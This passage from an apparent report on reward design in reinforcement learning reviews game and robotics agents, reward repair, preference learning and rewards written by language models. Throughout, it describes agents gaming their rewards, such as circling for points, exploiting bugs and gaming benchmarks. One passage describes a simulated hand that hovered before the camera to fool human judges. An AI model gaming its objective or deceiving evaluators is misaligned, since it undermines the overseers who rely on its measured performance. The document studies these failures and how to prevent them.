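The gap has since become much smaller. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, trained agents that beat the human record in 24 of 57 games, using a billion frames per game, or about six months of play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* puts this method's average at 76.67 per cent of the human records and states that no agent had reached 80 per cent. Scores vary widely between games. If each of the 24 games counts as 100 per cent or more, the other 33 average at most about 60 per cent.

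The evidence for 2026 is mostly about single games. In Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan's policies reach roughly a sixth of the human record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall, they reach about 91 per cent of the highest achievable score, which Ecoffet and colleagues give as 112,000.

### Limits set before training starts

Sometimes the designer's choices put the record out of reach, or make it worthless to the agent, before any search begins.

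Reward clipping is the clearest example. Toromanoff and colleagues, like many researchers, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Bowling, a long run of strikes leads to a single reward of 300 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than the reward for one pin. The agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one at a time. This earns more clipped reward but a lower game score, so it is a specification failure. Ecoffet and colleagues scaled the rewards instead of clipping them, and their Bowling policies averaged 260 points, against 69 for the best earlier program and 160 for the average human. They also changed the search method, so clipping may not explain the whole difference.

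Episode caps matter much less in most games. The table above shows scores for the same training runs under three time limits, so any differences come from the cap used in evaluation. Removing the 30-minute cap raised the mean by half, but the median by only 0.3 percentage points. In a typical game, the agent had either lost by 30 minutes or was scoring too slowly for more time to help.

In a game that a good player can continue indefinitely, the time limit can decide whether an agent outscores a human. Ecoffet and colleagues' best Montezuma's Revenge policies averaged 1,731,645 points within a limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. At the same rate, they would have scored about 470,000 in 30 minutes, well below the human record. With no limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of continuous play. No person could play for that long, so comparing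 its score with a human's partly measures endurance.

The score counter can also hide good play. In Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent that played almost perfectly ended up with a seemingly random score between zero and a million.

Coarse timing rules out some techniques. A frame-perfect input must start on one exact frame, but an agent that chooses an action every fourth frame can start a press on only a quarter of the frames, and it can't tap a button for a single frame. With the Atari benchmark's "sticky actions", the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A trick that needs ten exact presses would then work about 6 per cent of the time ($0.75^{10}$). Human record holders didn't have this handicap. Rainbow's median fell from 4.20 to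 2.61 per cent when Toromanoff and colleagues introduced sticky actions, but they made two other rule changes at the same time.

Coarse timing can't be the general explanation, though. An agent for the racing game Gran Turismo beat the best human drivers while making only ten decisions per second. Driving a smooth line may need less precision than a trick that depends on a single frame.

A better test of missing observations comes from Trackmania, a series of racing games. One agent received 19 distances from the centre of the screen to the edges of the road, so it could detect the next turn but not the one after. In a 2023 bachelor's thesis, Laurens Neinders gave the agent a description of the track's curves further ahead. *Trackmania I*, a history of such agents up to early 2024, reports that the time on a test track fell from 44.4 to 38.4 seconds. An average human needed 37.0 seconds and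 the best human 34.3. If nothing else important changed, the new input closed about 60 per cent of the gap to the best human time.

The programmer AndrejGobeX instead kept the distances and tried three learning algorithms. On three tracks, the best of them was still 4 to 13 per cent slower than AndrejGobeX's own laps. But agents don't always need rich inputs. Bluemax666's agent came within 0.3 seconds of the world record on a training map using only the screen image and the car's speed.

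### Record play that the search doesn't find

In other cases the agent could play like the record holder, and would earn more reward by doing so, but never learns to.

Researchers usually attribute an agent's failure to find the best known solution to too little exploration. In Kangaroo, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the second. In Bank Heist, it found a bonus that reappears whenever the player changes level, and it spent the rest of training collecting it. The agent fell into very similar loops in Krull, Elevator Action and Tutankham. Reward clipping may have contributed, because it gives a small bonus the same reward as a large one.

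Fan and colleagues tested the effect of exploration more directly. Their agent trains three policies with different discount factors and reward scales, and mixes them to choose its actions:

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \omega_i\,\text{softmax}_{\tau_i}\big(\Phi_i(a \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is policy $i$'s rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, $\omega_i$ is the policy's share in the mixture, and $\tau_i$ sets how strongly it favours its highest-rated actions. Before each episode, a controller picks the shares and the values of $\tau$. It favours settings that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Scores fell when Fan and colleagues made the three policies identical, and fell further when they replaced the mixture with a single policy. Scores also fell when the controller chose at random from the full range of behaviour, which suggests that the agent needs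 to select useful behaviours as well as have varied ones available.

Short horizons have the same effect as weak exploration when a technique's rewards come late. In Riverraid, the player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or fly over it to refuel and play longer. The agents shot the fuel and died early. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of background knowledge, since a person knows what fuel is for. That seems right, but an agent that learned to value rewards far enough ahead wouldn't need that knowledge.

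Lengthening the horizon can also slow learning, however. Rulka's *Temporal Mini-Race Duration*, part of the documentation of a Trackmania project, compares agents that look 3.5, 7 and 14 seconds ahead. Over 55 minutes of training, the 14-second agent did worse than the 7-second one. The 3.5-second agent ended slightly ahead but took 55 minutes to reach a time on the track A01 that the 7-second agent had reached in 20. The test was short, and the longest horizon might have helped with more training.

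More play can raise an agent's scores substantially. Toromanoff and colleagues used ten copies of an agent instead of one to collect experience in three games. This gave about 1.2 billion frames instead of 200 million, with the same number of learning updates. The score rose from about 28,000 to 274,000 in Asterix, from 7,400 to 24,000 in Space Invaders and from 6,100 to 9,900 in Ms. Pac-Man. But more play doesn't always help. PedroAI, an agent that practised on hundreds of Trackmania maps in turn, stopped improving on almost all of them after 169 days, and its average times were mostly too slow for a bronze medal.

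The reward can also leave out what the record technique improves, as when fitness depends only on whether a car finishes and the technique only saves time. More often, the technique raises the reward only when the agent does it well. Good Trackmania players use the neo-slide to keep their momentum round sharp corners. They steer fully, release for a split second, then steer again while braking. A badly done neo-slide is slower than not sliding at all. If a bad one loses 0.3 seconds and a good one saves 0.1, sliding saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than three times in four.

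Yosh, a YouTuber who trains Trackmania agents, reasoned that his agent must have stumbled on the neo-slide during hundreds of hours of driving but had no reason to keep it. He then rewarded every neo-slide, useful or not. The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him* describes the agent snaking down the straights to collect the reward. After Yosh removed the bonus, the agent gradually gave up the slides that didn't help and kept those that did. The original reward had therefore favoured the technique all along, and the agent had missed it because of a failure in search.

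Permanent bonuses worked less well for Rulka. In Rulka's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)*, an agent with small bonuses for two kinds of slide first finished after 19 minutes of training, compared with 8 minutes without the bonuses. After four hours, its best time on A01 was 24.94 seconds, compared with 24.53 without them. An agent that could already drive stopped finishing when the bonuses were ten times larger. Each of these results comes from a single run. Another Rulka agent reached 24.15 seconds with bonuses introduced midway through training, but Rulka's *Experiment* lists so many other differences that the bonuses may have contributed little to that time.

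### Agents that passed the human record

Agents have beaten the best humans in Gran Turismo and on many Trackmania tracks, with rewards that were mostly about progress along the road.

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sports Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) rewarded the agent for progress along the centre line of the track, because a lap time is available only once per lap. They also penalised it for hitting walls, and the penalty grew with the car's kinetic energy. The agent beat the best human lap times in three settings.

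GT Sophy, the agent that Wurman and colleagues presented in 2022, received a similar reward every 0.1 seconds, according to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer*. Leaving the track at a corner would have been faster, but the game penalised this by 28 seconds. To speed up learning, the designers added a penalty for slipping tyres. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On From Nature Cover to Open Frontier* states that the agent learned from experience rather than from human demonstrations. It therefore had to find its own racing lines, although the designers had built a good deal of driving advice into the reward.

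Linesight, a project for an older version of Trackmania, reports that its agent beat ten of twelve world records in the official campaign. The runs don't count on the leaderboards because they are tool-assisted. Rulka's *Configuration Guide*, which documents a project based on Linesight's code, gives a reward of 0.01 points per metre along the centre line and a penalty of 0.0012 points per millisecond. For a drive of $D$ metres that lasts $T$ seconds, this adds up to

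$$R = 0.01\,D - 1.2\,T$$

A car at 50 metres per second gains 0.5 points and loses 1.2 each second, so almost any driving loses points. If the learner counted reward until the end of the episode, crashing early could score better than driving on, as it did for the wolf that ran into rocks. The learner avoids this by valuing each situation by its total undiscounted reward over the next seven seconds. Every car still on the road loses the same 8.4 points in that window, so the time penalty cancels and only distance matters. This assumes that the learner doesn't treat a run cut short for lack of progress as a real ending. Near the finish, the penalty matters again because a car that crosses the line sooner avoids the rest of it.

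A good slide gets the car further within seven seconds, so the reward for distance favours it almost at once. Rulka lists the slide bonuses in the Linesight settings as zero, yet Linesight's agent learned to drift from this reward. Yosh rewarded his agent for sliding, and its best time on one track was 29.00 seconds. The professional player Wirtual beat that by 0.02 seconds after more than ten hours of trying. The next day, Linesight announced a time half a second faster than either.

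Yosh also tried to beat the record for A01, the first track in Trackmania. The best human time, 23.79 seconds, had stood for two years. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* reports that Yosh's agent came within hundredths of a second of that time after 400 hours of training and eventually beat it.

Go-Explore passed the human record in Montezuma's Revenge only when its designers defined by hand which situations its archive should treat as the same place. Without this help, it reached less than 4 per cent of that record. The agent found its own route through the rooms, but the designers told it which differences between situations mattered, much as the Trackmania designers supplied the line of the road.

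### New bugs and missed tricks

It seems odd that agents find bugs no human knew about, such as the blinking cubes in Q\*bert, but miss tricks that any keen player could explain to them. One explanation has four premises:

1. A search guided by score keeps a new behaviour only if early, clumsy versions of it raise the score.
2. Some bugs pay well even for clumsy or random play.
3. People rarely play that way, so these bugs can stay unknown for decades.
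4. Many record techniques score worse than ordinary play until a player does them well, and people persist because somebody has told them it's worth it.

If all four hold, the same kind of search should find certain unknown bugs and miss certain famous tricks.

Breakout supports the first premise. Agents found the well-known tunnel by themselves, and because bricks at the side also score, a half-finished tunnel loses nothing. Players also know the neo-slide well, but a half-finished one loses time. Whether agents find a trick depends on whether their first attempts are rewarded, not on whether humans know it. The premise doesn't apply to novelty search, which can keep a behaviour that scores badly.

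The second premise fits Q\*bert well, since aimless hopping earned a very high score on average even though it usually failed to trigger the bug. A neo-slide saves only a fraction of a second, so one success can't make up for many failures. If the explanation is right, agents will mostly miss bugs that, unlike Q\*bert's, need long, exact sequences of actions.

The third premise is the weakest. Nobody has measured how often people finish a level of Q\*bert and then hop around aimlessly for half an hour, though it is plausibly rare. People also find plenty of strange bugs, and nobody has counted how many of those the agents missed. Part of the puzzle may come from reporting, since a bug that no human knew about makes a better story than one that an agent failed to find.

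Yosh's temporary bonus is good evidence for the fourth premise, because it gave the agent a reason to practise the trick, as a friend's advice might for a human player. Linesight's agent shows that a search can get through the clumsy stage without such help if it has enough attempts and a reward that responds within seconds.

A famous trick usually comes from thousands of people who practised for years and copied each other's discoveries, so comparing an agent with "humans" means comparing it with a whole community rather than one player. After 80 hours of training at nine times normal speed, Linesight's agent finished Hockolicious, a Trackmania map from 2008, in 54.06 seconds. That time would have tied for 20th place among human players, who had needed six years to reach it.

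## Changing the reward after an exploit is found

Designers who find an exploit usually repair the reward by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how they write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward to remove the unwanted incentive, and train again. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all eight research teams that explained how they designed a driving agent's reward had worked in roughly this way. Only one of the ten papers it examined fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so outsiders could rarely check the incentives.

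The invented platform level with reappearing coins shows why one repair often leads to another. Circling near the start for 60 seconds earns about 60 points, and a 40-second run to the flag earns 20. If the designer adds 50 points for the flag, the run earns 70 and beats circling, but an agent that circles for 20 seconds and then runs earns 80 to 90. To discourage circling, the designer subtracts 1.2 points per second, which makes the straight run best, with 22 points. But a beginning agent that can't yet cross the pits loses about 12 points by circling until time runs out and at most 6 by falling into the first pit and dying after five seconds, so the population first learns to fall into the pit.

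Some repairs avoid this by changing the episode's rules instead of the points, like the check that removed copies of Montezuma's Revenge after the key trick. Mudireddy and Patibandla, who built several such protections for Pokémon Red, defend them as a necessary step between toy problems and agents that can finish the game. A repair can also stop being useful, as the posture penalties in QWOP did once the agent could stride.

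### Thirty people and a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design rewards. More than half were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty, a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward per step for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

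A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97 per cent of participants used a more complicated reward, and 53 per cent submitted one whose best policy was not the intended one in at least one layout. Most of the faulty rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

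The commonest mistake was to rate how good each situation is and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. This looks sensible, but the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that does so is thirsty about one step in ten, so it averages

$$0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.17$$

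points per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. A round trip brings about 10 points from eating, −9 for walking to the water hungry and thirsty, and at most 2.7 for walking back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

A reward can also suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. With rewards of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, in the same order, agents trained with DDQN spent an average total of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or about 46 per episode. With A2C, the average total was 107 steps. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the gap was so large. In 30 repeats, the gap shrank to roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000, with the DDQN total still about nine times as high.

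They tested the participants' rewards in the same way. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. A designer who repairs a reward and later changes the algorithm therefore can't assume that the repair still helps, though this matters less to someone who needs only one agent and already has one that works. The study covers only one game, and professional designers have more than an hour to design a reward.

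### Better agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt kept faulty rewards fixed and made the agents more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments: the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, an epidemic and a diabetes patient. For each, they trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and compared the score on the faulty reward with the score on the intended one.

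| Environment | Fault in the written reward | Did the intended score fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
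| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

When the reward was average speed, small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, a higher-reward strategy that the small networks had not found. Suppose ten cars travel at 30 metres per second and would slow to 25 to let an eleventh join them. The average speed is 25 if the eleventh car merges and about 27 if it stays on the ramp forever.

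The sudden drops are the most worrying for anyone who relies on watching the agent, because a reward can look sound with every agent tested so far. A positive correlation between the written and intended scores isn't much comfort either, since it appeared in most of these environments, including ones where the agents exploited the reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

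The researchers put the faults in these rewards on purpose, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. More skill can also help, as in Riverraid, where larger networks flew better, shot less, and scored more points by surviving longer. But a few agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start while the clock runs, which let them survive without shooting.

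Theory gives a reason not to expect a final repair. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. The result doesn't imply that the best policy under the written reward is bad, or that a search will reach the policies that the written and intended rewards rank differently.

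### Rewarding only the result

The simplest alternative is to delete the intermediate rewards and reward the agent only for what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues compared 107 reward functions that participants had written for Hungry Thirsty, and the one that rewarded the agent only for not being hungry performed best with both PPO and A2C.

The main objection is that an untrained agent may never achieve the result even once, as with the Pokémon agent that lost its exploration reward. The result can also be hard to describe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. A correct reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the block to be aligned with the blue one.

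Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Potential-based shaping makes the learning reward harmless in theory, under the conditions described earlier. Even without that guarantee, a separate definition of the task lets a designer notice when the training reward rises but performance on the task doesn't.

### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

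Adding objectives requires an exchange rate, such as 5 points per coin against 1 per metre. A lexicographic ranking avoids this by comparing objectives in order, as a dictionary compares letters. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a series of filters. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$. Each objective then keeps only the policies that come within a tolerance $\epsilon_i$ of the best one left:

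$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\Big\}$$

If the flag ranks first and coins second, no number of coins can make up for missing the flag, except within the tolerance. But an ordering helps only if its objectives are the right ones. Murphy's program also used such orderings, and it paused Tetris just before losing.

Tolerances bring back some of the arbitrariness. With a tolerance of zero, a policy that reaches the flag 90.1 per cent of the time ranks above one that reaches it 90 per cent of the time and collects every coin. With a larger tolerance, the designer has to decide how much reliability to give up for coins, which is another exchange rate. Ranking the objectives doesn't help beginners either. Ada, Ben and Cleo all miss the flag, so the second objective decides among them, and if that objective is coins, Ben wins again.

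The strongest objection to such rankings is that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't fit them. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods had no guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that can follow it, doesn't apply. If the ranking is "collect five coins, then be quick", the right move at a given spot depends on how many coins the agent already has. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and demonstrate them on benchmark problems, but say only that their method has the potential to solve these difficulties.

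### Learning the reward from people

After the boat race in CoastRunners, OpenAI proposed three remedies. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the course. People could judge the agent's episodes, and a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, such as one for finishing races.

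OpenAI conceded that the inferred reward could be wrong. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor problem even where the stakes are much higher. If a neural network represents the reward, it may also assign high values to strange situations that correspond to no sensible goal. Imitation has a different limit, as QWOP showed, because it requires someone who can already play well.

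Human judgement has become the most developed of the three. A person sees two episodes, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and picks the better one. The algorithm then fits a reward $\hat r$ so that

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(\tau_1) - \hat r(\tau_2))}}$$

where $\hat r(\tau)$ is the total reward of an episode. The larger the difference, the more confidently the formula predicts the choice. An agent then trains on $\hat r$.

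Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to repair a written reward instead of learning one from scratch. They add a correction $g$ to the reward and collect comparisons between the current agent and a mediocre but safe reference policy. In the coin level, a person would prefer the run worth 20 points to the circling worth 60. The correction could either raise the run or lower the circling by more than 40 points. Their method tends to lower the reward of the worse episode, and it leaves the reward alone where it already agrees with the person. On the benchmark of Pan and colleagues, it matched or beat every alternative they tried and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the comparisons were simulated by applying the formula above to the intended reward. The simulated judges sometimes chose wrongly, but an agent could not deceive them.

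Real judges are easier to fool. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. Pan and colleagues list similar failures in games. In Pong, an agent with a learned reward hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents achieved high predicted scores but low real ones when the researchers stopped updating the learned reward. More comparisons can correct such errors, so this method also allows repeated repairs. The person only has to recognise bad play, which is easier than writing a formula to prevent it.

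### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, leave the designer's reward as it is but have the agent treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ the intended one, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*)$$

The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose $\tilde r$ if training on it produces behaviour that scores well under $r^*$ in the training environment. Suppose a designer rewards distance in levels that contain no lava. Intended rewards that give lava a negative, zero or even positive value would all have led to the same choice, so they remain possible. In a new level with lava, a cautious agent allows for the possibility that the intended reward penalises lava and goes round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method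 on navigation in a ten-by-ten grid, where it reduced the harm from a reward that failed in new surroundings.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the written reward has to work approximately in training. Most of the exploits in this report violate this assumption. The CoastRunners reward failed in the game OpenAI used it for, so the inference would count circling as evidence of what the designers wanted. The Hungry Thirsty study fits the assumption better because many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in others.

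*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) therefore searches for environments in which the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer before the agent encounters them. For a simulated car, one of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward as written led to a crash. A simple measure of difficulty would have rated this road as easy and skipped it. The search improved rewards faster than picking environments at random or by difficulty, although a program again took the place of a human designer.

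### Rewards written by language models

In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write and revise the reward function. They gave it a description of the task and the simulator's code, and it wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained an agent on each, kept the reward whose agent did best, and gave GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each part of that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 variations. Each run had five rounds, and each task had five runs, for a total of up to 400 reward functions per task.

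The paper reports that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

This is evolution with rewards as the candidates, so it needs a fitness function of its own. If $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the agent that results from training on reward $R$, the system looks for

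$$R^* = \arg\max_R \ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

People still have to supply $F$, the measure that judges the trained agents, and two searches can now exploit any gap between $F$ and what people intended. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want. When they replaced the automatic summaries with a person's written comments, a humanoid robot learned to run more slowly and steadily, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the faster one.

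In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) dropped $F$ during the search. Their instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. A model that can process video compared the trained agents in pairs. The model agreed with human experts 74 per cent of the time, close to the 79 per cent agreement among the experts themselves. When it had video but no driving data, its agreement with the experts fell to 63 per cent.

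A person also commented on the best agent of each round. All ten final agents then kept collisions and time off the track within the limits set by GT Sophy, the earlier champion agent, and three finished higher on average than it did. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten stayed within the limits. The researchers also had to repair the final evaluation, which they used to judge the rewards. Some agents had gained places by illegal shortcuts, so the researchers included time off the track in the evaluation.

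*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these systems and tests 30 of their design choices, only four of which clearly help. It also provides the clearest evidence that benchmark scores can be gamed. The benchmarks judge agents by rewards that the benchmarks' makers wrote. On tasks in which a humanoid robot has to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the available score, but two raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these scored about as well. On another task, an agent meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

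The raters were two of the paper's authors. An odd gait isn't a failure for someone who only wants the robot to move forward. The arm's behaviour is harder to excuse, but using a video judge instead of the score might not have caught it, because force is difficult to see. The raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated strongly with the benchmark for simple manipulation (0.78), but only weakly for the assistance tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26).

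### Four scores to calculate before training

Designers could have caught many of the specification failures in this report with a few lines of arithmetic. Before training, they can calculate the reward for the intended behaviour, standing still, ending the episode at once, and the best loop anyone can think of. The table shows these calculations for five rewards in the platform level, with a 60-second limit. In the top row, the loop is circling for coins. In the bottom row, it is running back and forth at 2.5 metres per second.

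| Reward | Run to the flag in 40 s | Stand still | Fall into the first pit after 5 s | Best loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per coin, and coins reappear | 20 | 0 | at most 10 | about 60 |
| 1 for the flag, −0.1 per second | −3 | −6 | −0.5 | −6 |
| 100 for the flag, −0.1 per second | 96 | −6 | −0.5 | −6 |
| 10 for the flag, +1 per second alive | 50 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| 1 per metre forwards, no loss for going back | 100 | 0 | 10 | 75 |

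The calculation rules out three of the rewards before any agent has played. The reward of 100 for the flag passes, although a beginner may still learn to fall first. The reward for metres passes only because of the time limit. Running back and forth earns 1.25 points per second, so if the limit were longer than 80 seconds, it would earn more than running to the flag. The designer should repeat the calculation after any change to the limit, and use the same discount factor as the agent.

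For behaviour between these extremes, a designer can rank some recorded episodes and count how often the reward puts them in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind, and warns that it misleads if the stated preferences aren't what the person wants. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used it to discard bad rewards before training, and found that it predicted which agent was better comfortably above chance only after about 100 comparisons. They had collected ten per round, for four rounds, in their own runs.

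The column for the best loop can only cover loops the designer thinks of, and nobody would have thought of the blinking cubes in Q\*bert. The table should also include the trained agent's score, because comparing it with the score for the intended behaviour shows whether to change the reward or the search.
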